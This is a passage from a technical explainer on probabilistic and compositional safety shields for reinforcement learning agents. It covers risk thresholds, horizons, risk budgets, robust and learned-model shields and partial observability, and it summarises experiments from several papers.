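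Carr and colleagues got a more encouraging result by removing the shield during training instead of after it. Their agents worked in six grid-based tasks in which they could see only part of their surroundings. The shield kept track of every state the agent might be in and allowed only actions that were safe in all of them. In some runs, Carr and colleagues switched the shield off after 1,000 of 5,000 attempts. In others they phased it out, applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so that the agent began to feel the consequences of unsafe actions while the shield still prevented most of them. The table gives the average number of violations per task:

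| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

Even the agents that lost their shield suddenly ended up with about half as many violations as those that never had one, the opposite of the result in Snake. Two differences probably explain this. The Snake agents could no longer learn when Könighofer and colleagues tested them, while Carr and colleagues' agents could adjust over 4,000 more attempts. Carr and colleagues' tasks were also so hard that many unshielded agents never learned to reach the goal, which made them easy to beat, whereas the unshielded Snake agent had learned to play well.

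Carr and colleagues recommend phasing out a shield mainly where it is stricter than necessary and where an occasional violation is unfortunate but not dangerous. Five violations are far fewer than 1,023, but an agent that must never enter a forbidden state still needs its shield.

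## Setting the permitted risk when outcomes are uncertain

A shield built from the winning region blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable failure, however unlikely that failure is. This can leave an agent with nothing useful to do. Suppose the brakes of the cart in the previous section sometimes fail, so that the cart keeps its speed when the agent brakes. In the worst case they fail every time, and any moving cart runs off the track. The winning region shrinks from 36 states to the 10 where the cart stands still. The shield then never lets a standing cart start and allows no action for a cart already moving.

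Leaving brake failures out of the model would restore the old shield but ignore a real danger. For parts that fail rarely but with serious results, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends including each failure in the model with its probability and accepting a low risk of harm. A shield that works this way is called a *probabilistic shield*.

### The least achievable risk

Let risk(*s*) be the lowest probability of ever reaching a forbidden state that any policy can achieve from state *s*. For a forbidden state it is 1. For any other state,

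risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × risk(*s′*)

risk(*s*) = the minimum of risk(*s*, *a*) over all actions *a*

where *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, and the sum covers all possible next states. The risk of an action is therefore the probability of failure if the agent takes that action now and makes the safest possible choices afterwards.

The equations can have several solutions. For a cart that is standing still and can stay there, one of the equations reduces to "risk(*s*) is at most risk(*s*)", which is true of any number. The correct solution is the smallest. A program can approach it by giving forbidden states the value 1 and all others 0, then applying the equations repeatedly. But if the program stops early, its values are too low, and a shield that relies on them could allow too much risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement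 Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses a method that also computes an upper bound and stops when the upper and lower bounds are close.

Suppose the cart's brakes fail on 1% of uses. At cell 8 and speed 2, braking works with probability 0.99 and takes the cart to cell 9 at speed 1, where it has to brake again and has a risk of 0.01. If the brakes fail at once, it crashes. The risk of braking is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199. The table gives this and two other states:

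| Cell and speed | Risk of braking | Risk of holding | Risk of accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4, speed 1 | 0.000000000001 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0002 |
| Cell 6, speed 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0199 | 1 |
| Cell 8, speed 2 | 0.0199 | 1 | 1 |

The states with a risk of 0 make up the winning region, so a shield that permits no risk is the shield from the previous section.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

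An absolute threshold allows an action if its risk is at most some fixed number. With a threshold of 0.01, the cart may do anything at cell 4 and must brake at cell 6. At cell 8 every action exceeds the threshold, although braking is clearly right. Pranger and Könighofer call such a state "dangerous", and their shield then falls back on the least risky action.

A relative threshold avoids the problem by comparing each action with the best one in the same state. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, proposed this because in some states every action is risky and one is still much safer than the rest. They had posted an earlier version in 2018 as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Their shield allows action *a* in state *s* if

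*δ* × risk(*s*, *a*) ≤ risk(*s*)

where *δ* is between 0 and 1. At *δ* = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at *δ* = 0 everything does. The safest action passes at any setting, so the agent always has something to do.

However, a ratio doesn't reflect how large the risks are. Holding is about 100 times as risky as braking at both cell 4 and cell 6. The shield allows holding at both cells when *δ* = 0.01 and blocks it at both when *δ* = 0.02, even though holding is about 200 million times as risky at cell 6 as at cell 4. If the safest action has no risk, every *δ* above 0 blocks all actions that carry risk. A standing cart has a risk-free action, so a relative threshold would never let it start.

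Jansen and colleagues also considered a stricter absolute threshold, *λ*, applied as if the agent will make the worst decisions after the current action instead of the best. An action that passes is safe enough whatever the agent does next. They warn that this may leave some states without an allowed action and restrict the agent too much. It would block every action the cart can take, because even a stationary cart could later accelerate off the end of the track.

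### How far ahead to look

If an agent runs forever, a small risk that never goes away becomes a certainty. Every action then has a risk of 1, so the shield can't distinguish between them. Designers therefore often calculate risk over only the next *h* steps. They use the same equations, with risk over *h* steps on the left and risk over *h* − 1 steps on the right. The 2025 review suggests setting *h* to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

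Jansen and colleagues looked ten steps ahead in the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They compared a learning agent with and without a shield over 300 training games on each maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield | Average score without | Average score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
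| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield raised the score on every maze but hardly helped the agent win against three or four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon was too short to stop several ghosts from surrounding the player. An action can appear safe over ten steps and still lead to capture on the eleventh.

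### Why small risks add up

A limit on each decision isn't a limit on the whole run. If an agent takes a 1% risk at each of 100 independent steps, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. The review gives a smaller example with four steps. At each one, the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The designer wants an overall risk of at most 0.1, so the agent may take B once. But an absolute threshold of 0.1 allows B every time, because the calculation assumes that the agent will choose A from then on. An agent that always chooses B fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

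A designer can get an overall guarantee by making the limit on each step small enough. Suppose the shield allows an action only if risk(*s*, *a*) is at most risk(*s*) + *ε*. The least achievable risk, averaged over the possible next states, then rises by at most *ε* per step, so after *N* steps its average is at most risk(*s*₀) + *Nε*, where *s*₀ is the starting state. A failed run counts as a risk of 1 in this average, so the probability of failure within *N* steps can't be higher than the average.

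For a limit of 10% over 100 steps, starting from a state with no risk, *ε* has to be 0.001. This is safe but stricter than necessary. An agent that took one action with a 1% risk and no risks after that would stay well within the 10% limit, but the shield would block that action.

### Which shields guarantee an overall limit

As the previous section mentioned, Heck and colleagues proved that when a rule permits some risk, no shield can always be both safe and maximally permissive. Their proof uses only a few states. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent left or right. On each side, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that certainly leads to a forbidden state. The overall limit on risk is 50%.

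An agent that is reckless on only one side, whether left or right, fails half the time, which is within the limit. A maximally permissive shield must therefore allow both kinds of agent. But each run covers only one side, so when an agent is reckless on the left, the shield can't determine what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield allows recklessness on both sides, an agent that is reckless on both fails every time.

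Any shield therefore has to make some assumption about the paths that the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues define three kinds:

| Shield | Assumption about the other paths | Always within the limit? | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The agent would have made the safest choices | No | Every policy that is within the limit, and some that aren't |
| Pessimistic | The agent would have made the riskiest choices | Yes | In tests, no more than a shield that permits no risk |
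| Saturated | The agent may take only the risks that the shield has already admitted | Yes | So much that allowing any further policy would break the limit |

To apply the optimistic assumption, the shield keeps a running total. Each step adds the extra risk of the agent's choice compared with the safest one, multiplied by the probability of the path up to that point. The shield intervenes once the total exceeds the limit minus risk(*s*₀). In the coin example, recklessness on the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit. Recklessness on the right adds the same amount in a different run, so the shield allows that too.

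A saturated shield could allow recklessness only on the left, only on the right, or in part on both sides. Heck and colleagues prove that at least one saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit, but they have no algorithm that is sure to finish building one. They instead work towards one gradually, starting from a shield that permits no risk. After each run, their program tries allowing each choice that the shield blocked and computes the highest risk that any agent could then reach. If that risk is within the limit, the choice stays allowed.

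The order matters, because an unimportant choice admitted early can use up risk that a more useful one needs later. The program also has to wait until a run is over before updating the shield. If it updated the shield during a run, the agent could gain permission to act recklessly on the left whenever it went left, and on the right whenever it went right. Each update would look safe on its own, but the agent would fail on every run.

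### The cost in permissiveness

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on small simulated tasks. The table below shows results for a greedy agent, which pursues reward without regard to safety, under an overall risk limit of 20%. In one task the agent manages power to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out, and in the other two it makes deliveries by drone. Each cell gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

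| Shield | Power management | Small drone task | Large drone task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 24.0% | 91.2% |
| No risk permitted | 0%, 77% allowed | 0%, 21% allowed | 0%, 16% allowed |
| Limit on added risk per step | 47.9%, 100% allowed | 24.0%, 100% allowed | 13.9%, 92% allowed |
| Built up during the runs | 6.2%, 87% allowed | 16.0%, 54% allowed | 19.7%, 73% allowed |
| Built beforehand from recorded runs | 9.7%, 91% allowed | 20.0%, 66% allowed | 20.0%, 74% allowed |

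The per-step limit had no effect on two tasks, and the agent's overall risk stayed above the permitted level on both. On the large drone task, it led to lower risk and blocked fewer choices than the shields with a guarantee, but a designer could not have known this without computing the overall risk for that particular agent.

The two shields in the bottom rows stayed within 20% everywhere and allowed far more than a shield that permits no risk. But they need a lot of data. In most cases, the shield built from recordings took about 40,000 construction steps to come close to its final permissiveness. Both shields also have to store what happened earlier in each run. An agent that chose its actions at random gained almost nothing on the drone tasks, probably because it seldom repeated the same sequence of events, so the shield's collected permissions rarely applied. A version that uses only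 the current state can reuse permissions more widely. On the small drone task, it allowed the random agent 81% of its choices, compared with 72% for the version with a memory, but it allowed the greedy agent only 24%, compared with 66%.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

Another way round the coin problem is to make the agent say in advance how it will divide its risk. In the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, each state carries a number that they call a "safety level", which is the highest probability of failure still permitted from that point. It starts at the overall limit. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a new level to each state that might come next, subject to two rules:

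1. The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, can't exceed the current level.
2. No state can receive a level below its least achievable risk.

A forbidden state has a least risk of 1, so the full probability of reaching one counts against the agent's permitted risk. In the coin example, the agent starts with 0.5 and has to choose levels for left and right that average 0.5 or less. To be reckless on the left, it needs a level of 1 there, which leaves 0 for the right. It could instead be reckless on the right, but it can't be reckless on both sides, because it has to choose both levels before the coin lands.

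The review's four-step example shows how the risk budget changes over time. With a limit of 0.2, the agent can take B immediately. This uses 0.1, and the agent survives with probability 0.9, so its remaining budget is (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.111. This is more than 0.1 because the limit is an average over all runs, including those that have already failed. The agent can take B again, which leaves about 0.012. That isn't enough to take B a third time with certainty, but the agent may take B with a probability of about 12% and A otherwise.

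Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a policy stays within the overall limit, during and after training, if it obeys the two rules and bases its choices only on the current state and safety level. They also prove that when the least risks are known exactly, the best policy under the rules earns as much reward as the best policy within the limit. With upper bounds instead of exact values, the reward approaches this optimum as the bounds tighten, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

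They tested the method on six simulated tasks with limits between 0.1% and 5%, including a version of *Pac-Man* with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, but much more slowly on two tasks where lava blocked the direct route to the goal and the agent had to find a bridge or a way round. Two standard methods that treat safety as a constraint on learning also seemed to learn the limit, but neither achieved a good reward on every task.

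The drawback is that the agent has to learn to manage a budget. A designer can put a threshold shield around a pre-trained agent, but that agent doesn't produce safety levels.

A budget can also cover costs instead of a single failure. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) limits the expected total cost of a run, using cost estimates that the agent learns as it goes. In one of the paper's examples, the limit is 0.5 and the best policy chooses with equal probability between a costly action and one with no cost. An ordinary shield would block the costly action. So would Sauté RL, an earlier method that tracks the remaining budget, because any run with that action exceeds 0.5. A limit on expected cost permits the mixture, even though half of the runs go over 0.5. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. The average is probably what matters for wear on a machine,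 but a low average dose doesn't help a patient who received too much.

### Shielding actions that take several steps

Some agents choose between *options*, courses of action that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction. A shield that checks one step at a time may approve the start of an option that ends badly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) assesses the option as a whole.

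*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that makes unsafe actions less likely instead of blocking them. The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then scales the results so that they total 1. If an agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, one certainly safe and the other safe half the time, the shield changes their probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3. The safety probabilities come from logical rules, such as "a move into a cell with a pedestrian is unsafe", so the shield doesn't need a model of the whole environment. But the rules normally cover only the next step.

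Ascari and colleagues define the safety of an option as the product of the safety probabilities of its steps, averaged over the ways the option might unfold. An option with ten steps that are each 99% safe is about 90% safe. The agent learns these values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the option towards the safety of that step multiplied by the estimated safety of the remaining steps, or by 1 if the option has ended.

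In their tests, a car had to cross a simulated city by choosing between four options, each of which drove it to the next junction in one direction. Pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours. They trained ten agents with each method on each of two maps:

| Map | Comparison method | Fewer violations if the agent learned option safety during training | Fewer violations if it learned option safety beforehand |
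|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with a forbidden zone | Options without a shield | 87% | Near-zero violations |
| Large, with a forbidden zone | Options with a safety constraint on learning | 83% | Near-zero violations |
| Small, where the car sometimes repeats its last move | One-step shield | 75% | 98% |
| Small, where the car sometimes repeats its last move | Options with a safety constraint on learning | 80% | 99% |

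On the large map, the agents with a shield that checked only one step ahead also had few violations, but they never learned to reach the goal. The comparison on the small map is more informative because every method found a good route there. The car repeated its previous move 30% of the time, and the one-step shield couldn't account for this early enough.

The figures for agents that learned option safety beforehand may be too favorable, because an agent has to drive to gather that experience and may commit violations while doing so. The tests also used correct rules, perfect sensors and options that the researchers designed by hand. The method reduces risk but sets no upper limit on it. The agent can still choose an unsafe option unless that option's estimated safety is 0, and risk adds up over successive options just as it does over single steps.

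### Tests in grid worlds

Pranger and Könighofer tested absolute thresholds in June 2026 with MiniGridSafe, a set of grid environments that accompanies their shielding library. It adds slippery tiles, actions that may repeat themselves and other moving characters to MiniGrid, a popular set of simple tasks for learning agents. The software writes the shield's model directly from the environment, so the two always match. They trained agents on two of the grids and averaged the results over five runs for each setting:

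| Grid | Danger | Thresholds | With a shield | Without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery cliff | On some tiles, a 10% chance of slipping north or south, possibly into lava | 0.01 and 0.001 | High reward early in training and few violations | Reasonable reward in the end, but violations throughout |
| Patrolling opponent | The opponent may catch the agent | 0 | Learned quickly to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent | Low reward and a steadily rising number of catches |

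On the cliff, the threshold effectively set how far the agent had to stay from the lava. The shielded agents still had a few violations, which a threshold above 0 permits. By the argument about adding up risks, a threshold of 0.001 keeps the overall risk of a 100-step attempt below about 10% if the start is nearly free of risk. A threshold of 0.01 gives no guarantee over 100 steps.

Pranger and Könighofer assumed the patrolling opponent would make the worst possible moves for the agent, instead of estimating how it usually moves. A threshold of 0 was possible because the agent could always get away. Five runs on two small grids show that the software works, but they are little help in choosing a threshold for a larger task.

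### Choosing a threshold

The easiest starting point is the acceptable risk for a whole run, expressed as a number of failures. With a limit of 1% per trip, a warehouse whose robots make a thousand trips a day could have an average of up to ten failures a day. The designer can then compute risk(*s*₀), the least achievable risk from the start. If this is above the limit, no shield can meet it, and somebody has to accept more risk or change the environment, for example by fitting better brakes.

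A shield that tracks a budget needs only the overall limit. For a shield with a limit on each step, a cautious choice is to subtract risk(*s*₀) from the overall limit and divide the rest by the largest possible number of steps. This will often be too strict, so it is worth trying higher values in simulation and measuring both the reward and the overall risk. This takes little extra work because the program computes the risks once and only the cut-off changes.

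Several signs suggest that a threshold is too strict:

- The agent stops making progress or never reaches its goal, like the car with the one-step shield on the large map.
- The shield often has to use its fallback because no action passes.
- The shield blocks many choices of an agent that would have been safe enough without it. In one of Heck and colleagues' tasks, a greedy agent had an overall risk of 12.5% and the limit was 20%, yet a shield that permitted no risk allowed just 2% of its choices.

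A threshold is probably too loose if the shield almost never intervenes and the agent fails as often as it would without the shield, as happened with the per-step limit in the power-management task. A high reward does not show that the agent is safe, because the unshielded agents on the slippery cliff also earned reasonable rewards.

Some designers change the threshold while the agent is running. When an agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues loosen the shield slightly, then restore the old setting as soon as progress resumes. The 2025 review suggests tightening a shield when the agent learns behaviour that brings it close to danger, and relaxing it as the agent becomes more skilled. But every looser period adds to the overall risk, so the designer has to include it in the total. Changing the shield also undermines the argument that learning will still converge, which depends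 on the shield's corrections staying the same.

Checking a low limit takes many runs. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. If failures are more common than a proven limit permits, the probabilities in the model are probably wrong. Lowering the threshold is then the wrong response, because the shield would calculate the new cut-off from the same probabilities.

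## Shielding when the model is large, learned or wrong

A single cart on its ten-cell track has 40 states outside the forbidden area, so a computer finds its winning region at once. A shield that keeps several carts from colliding has to cover every combination of their positions and speeds. Two carts have 40² = 1,600 combinations, five have about 100 million, and ten have about ten quadrillion. The algorithm that computes the winning region has to go through every combination at least once, and a probabilistic shield needs a risk for every action in each one.

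### Leaving out what doesn't affect safety

The simplest way to handle a large model is to compute the shield from a smaller one. In *Pac-Man*, each of forty dots is either eaten or not, which multiplies the number of states by about a trillion. The dots affect the score but not whether a ghost can catch the player, so Jansen and colleagues compute their shield from only the safety-relevant part of the game, while the learning agent still sees all of it.

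Alshiekh and colleagues call such a simplified model an *abstraction*. It has to allow everything the real environment can do, or the guarantee fails. If it allows more, the shield is still safe but may be too strict, and Könighofer and colleagues warn that a coarse abstraction can stop an agent from exploring properly.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the abstraction has special states for unpredicted behaviour, and the game used to compute the shield counts all of these states as safe, whatever happens in them. If a cart slides on a track that the designer modelled as dry, its shield may therefore stop blocking actions just when it is needed. A designer can also use these states as an alarm, by programming the system to stop the cart or call a person as soon as the system enters one.

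### Looking a few steps ahead during operation

Könighofer and colleagues avoid the full list of states by computing the shield while the agent is running. This works because many agents don't have to make a decision at every step. A snake in their two-player game chooses a direction only at crossings, so the program can use the time it spends in a corridor:

1. When the snake enters a corridor, the program works out where the opponent could be by the time the snake reaches the next crossing.
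2. For each exit from that crossing, it computes the lowest achievable risk of a collision within the next *h* steps.
3. If the opponent makes a choice in the meantime, the program can drop the possibilities which that choice rules out and update the risks.
4. At the crossing, the shield blocks the exits that are too risky.

With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every timed calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three. Near 30 steps the average was more than ten seconds and the worst cases took minutes. For comparison, Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to compute a ten-step shield in advance for a similar game. The computation still grows exponentially, but with the length of the horizon instead of the size of the map.

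In one test with a 15-step horizon, the learning agent never lost a training game because of a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield on, while an agent without a shield won 54.

As in *Pac-Man*, the shield misses dangers beyond its horizon, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points. They also can't guarantee that a calculation will finish in time, so the agent needs a harmless way to wait. A warehouse robot can usually stand still for a few seconds, but a car on a motorway can't. Late calculations and crossings without a good exit are easy to log, and an increase in either suggests that the horizon no longer fits the environment.

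### Separate shields for separate agents

Designers can also split up the risk calculation. Jansen and colleagues compute the risk from each ghost separately and combine the results, reasoning that crashing into one ghost is statistically independent of crashing into another. But the player can run only one way at a time. If it is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end, it could escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so both separate calculations give a low risk even though the player is trapped. This may be another reason their shield did so little against three or four ghosts.

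When a designer controls all the agents, each agent's shield can rely on guarantees about the others. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses this idea, known as *assume-guarantee reasoning*. In a line of ten cars, for example, the first car's shield guarantees that the car never brakes hard. The second car's shield assumes this when it works out a safe distance and guarantees the same about its own car, and so on down the line. If each car has 40 states, the first shield covers 40 states and the other nine cover 1,600 each. That makes 14,440 in total, whereas a single shield for all ten cars would have to cover about ten quadrillion. The cars don't have to communicate while driving.

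The first car can never brake hard, even when the road behind it is empty. A joint shield could have allowed hard braking in that case.

The chain has to start with an agent that assumes nothing about the others. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops this requirement and lets each agent's shield rely on all the other agents meeting their obligations. For example, each robot in a corridor might keep to its right on the assumption that the others do the same. These mutual assumptions are sound if every robot keeps its obligation for one more step whenever all of them have kept theirs so far, because no robot can then be the first to break the contract. If one breaks it anyway, for instance because of a broken wheel, the guarantees for all the others lapse too. Each obligation concerns only one agent's own behaviour, so a monitor can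 tell which agent broke it.

### Worst-case shields from interval probabilities

All of these methods still need a model, and the thresholds in the previous section also need its probabilities. Estimating these from the frequencies observed in tests can be dangerous. If the cart's brakes work in all of 100 tests, the estimated failure rate is 0, and a shield based on that estimate would restore the speed limits for perfect brakes.

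An interval is safer. The standard 95% confidence interval for no failures in 100 tests runs from 0 to about 3.6%. At cell 8 and speed 2, where the cart has to brake successfully twice, the risk could therefore be as high as 7%. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper end of the interval falls to 0.37% and the worst-case risk to about 0.7%. A shield based on intervals uses this worst case everywhere:

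risk(*s*, *a*) = the maximum of Σ *P*(*s′*) × risk(*s′*) over all distributions *P* that fit the intervals for *s* and *a*

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) combine such intervals with the risk budget from the previous section in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, every policy that obeys the shield stays within the overall risk limit, during and after training. They also prove that the shield allows every policy that would be safe for all the probabilities in the intervals, provided that the risks are exact and the abstraction doesn't merge states that matter to the policy.

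The guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, which was 95% in the tests. Up to one in twenty models learned this way could therefore be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover a shield built from a wrong model. All the intervals in a model have to be right, so each one needs a much higher confidence than the model as a whole. With 1,000 transitions, each interval can have at most a 0.005% probability of being wrong.

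Testing alone cannot prove that a transition never happens. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. Under the second assumption, every possible transition would eventually show up in the tests.

They also need a simulator that can run every action in every state. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each state-action pair in two versions of each of three environments: media streaming, *Pac-Man* and a grid with bombs. For the cart, taking 1,000 samples for each of three actions in 40 states would mean 120,000 trials, many ending in crashes that would be harmless in a simulator but not on a real track.

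The robust shields met the required level of safety throughout the tests. Shields based on observed frequencies often missed it with few or moderately many samples, even though their agents earned high rewards. With little data, the robust shields greatly reduced the agent's reward, and on a slippery version of *Pac-Man* there were at first too few samples to build one. With more data, the rewards approached those earned with a shield that used the true probabilities. Each measurement came from only 15 test games on each of three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the tests are.

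If the system makes a transition in operation that the model rules out, the designer can tell immediately that the model is wrong. Wrong probabilities take longer to notice. If brakes wear out, for example, the designer has to keep counting failures and checking whether their rate is still within the model's interval.

### Updating the shield from the agent's own experience

Without a simulator that can start in any state, the agent has to collect the data. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, and that the probabilities don't change. The agent records every transition, and after every 1,000 training episodes the program re-estimates the probabilities and builds a new shield from them. By default,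 the shield allows an action if the agent can then keep its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. If no action passes, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

A cautious shield can keep blocking an action that is safe. An action the agent has never tried has a wide risk interval, so its worst-case risk is high and the shield blocks it. The agent then never collects the data that could show the action is safe. An *optimistic* shield uses the best case instead. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks it and an optimistic one allows it.

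Brorholt and colleagues mostly keep the worst case but let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. When they limited the random choices to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. The random steps rule out a safety guarantee during training. There isn't a strict guarantee afterwards either, because the default method of estimating intervals has no proven confidence level and the shield limits only the risk of each decision.

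In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities, and usually to fewer than no shield. Two of the environments also show how much depends on the horizon. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table gives the final policy's average reward, followed by its share of unsafe episodes, over 100 training runs:

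| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57, 40.1% unsafe | 24.61, 47.1% unsafe |
| 50 | 9.57, 40.1% unsafe | 19.36, 13.2% unsafe |
| 100 | 5.12, 0.0% unsafe | 8.27, 4.0% unsafe |
| 200 | 5.12, 0.0% unsafe | 1.24, 1.5% unsafe |

In the gravity environment, an unshielded agent earned a reward of 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. The adaptive shield with a 100-step horizon was about as safe, but its agent earned less than half as much because the shield lacked the true probabilities.

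More caution didn't always make the agent safer. In an aircraft environment, where another plane changes altitude at random, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found a mediocre route early and visited it often, so the intervals there were narrow and the route looked safer than unexplored alternatives. The shield then kept the agent on it. More frequent updates didn't reliably help either. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced unsafe episodes from 8.2% to 0.0% in the gravity environment, but raised them from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft one.

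The aircraft shield used its fallback rule most of the time, which warns that either the environment is dangerous or the estimates are too rough to show that anything is safe. Observing a transition that the model rules out would again prove the model wrong. If the probabilities drift, the long-run estimates will lag behind because they include old records, so a designer should compare them with recent frequencies.

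### Certifying a learned safe set on separate data

Counting transitions requires data about each state, which isn't possible when position and speed can take any value. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) generalise from one state to another by making a stronger assumption, that the probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of known *features*, which are numbers computed from the state and the action. The designer supplies the features, and the method estimates the weights from data.

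Their method looks for a set of states in which the agent can remain for *N* steps with probability at least 1 − *ε*:

1. Start with all the states that are not forbidden.
2. From the data collected so far, estimate the agent's best chance of staying in the set for *N* steps from each state, and subtract a margin for uncertainty.
3. Remove the states whose reduced estimate is below 1 − *ε*, and repeat step 2 until the set stops shrinking.
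4. Collect fresh data and do the calculation once more for the final set. Accept the set only if every state in it passes.

Step 4 is necessary because the search tries many sets and may end with one that looks safe only because of chance errors in the data. Testing that set on the same data would repeat the errors. Hashimoto and colleagues require the fresh data to come from an independent run whose policy doesn't depend on anything the learner has done. Each later update of the shield needs another fresh batch. A set that passes has the required property with a confidence chosen in advance.

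The agent also needs an initial safe set, with known safe actions, before it can begin learning. For horizons longer than one step, the guarantee is only that a safe continuation exists, and an agent that picks freely from the permitted actions at every step may not follow it.

They tested the method on a version of MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. They trained two kinds of learning agent, each with 30 random seeds:

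| Learning algorithm | Runs with no unsafe step, without and with a shield | Runs that reached the goal, without and with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 and 30 | 23 and 28 |
| SARSA | 9 and 30 | 23 and 20 |

Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the shielded SARSA agents reached the goal less often because the shield blocked some of the aggressive moves that build up speed. Thirty runs without a violation are encouraging, but a method that fails in almost 10% of runs would still have a one in twenty chance of that result. The experiments also used a hand-tuned margin in step 2 instead of one derived from the confidence level. They show that the shield can work well in practice, but they don't test the guarantee.

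If the features describe the environment badly, the car will leave the accepted set more often than *ε* allows. These exits are easy to count because the shield works only inside the set, so the run has to stop or reset each time the car leaves. Repeated rejections in step 4 are harder to interpret because they can result from either poor features or too little data.

### When the agent can't see the whole state

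A shield also needs the agent's current state as input. When sensors show only part of that state, the shield can use a list of possible states instead, as Carr and colleagues' shield does. For example, if the cart at cell 6 couldn't measure its speed, it would have to brake because it might be moving at speed 3.

This makes the shield far larger, since it now needs an entry for every possible list of states, and the cart's 40 states can form about a trillion lists. Carr and colleagues do, however, need to know only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. The model may safely include transitions that never happen if the rule only forbids certain states. But if the shield must also keep the goal reachable, the transitions have to be exactly right, because the agent might otherwise rely on a route that doesn't exist.

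A transition missing from the model is dangerous because the shield can drop the true state from its list of possible states. If the next observation fits none of the remaining states, it reveals the error. Otherwise, the shield keeps checking actions against the wrong states without warning.

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) reduce the size of the problem by dividing the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computing a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all the shields permit it.

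| Task | States | Time for one shield | Time for separate shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with hidden traps, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze with hidden traps, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Evading a faster robot, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercepting a robot, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

The single shield failed on the larger maze, which has just 401 states, because the agent sees only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or on an ordinary square. Far more lists of states therefore fit its observations than in the evasion task, where the agent can see nearby squares and scan the whole grid.

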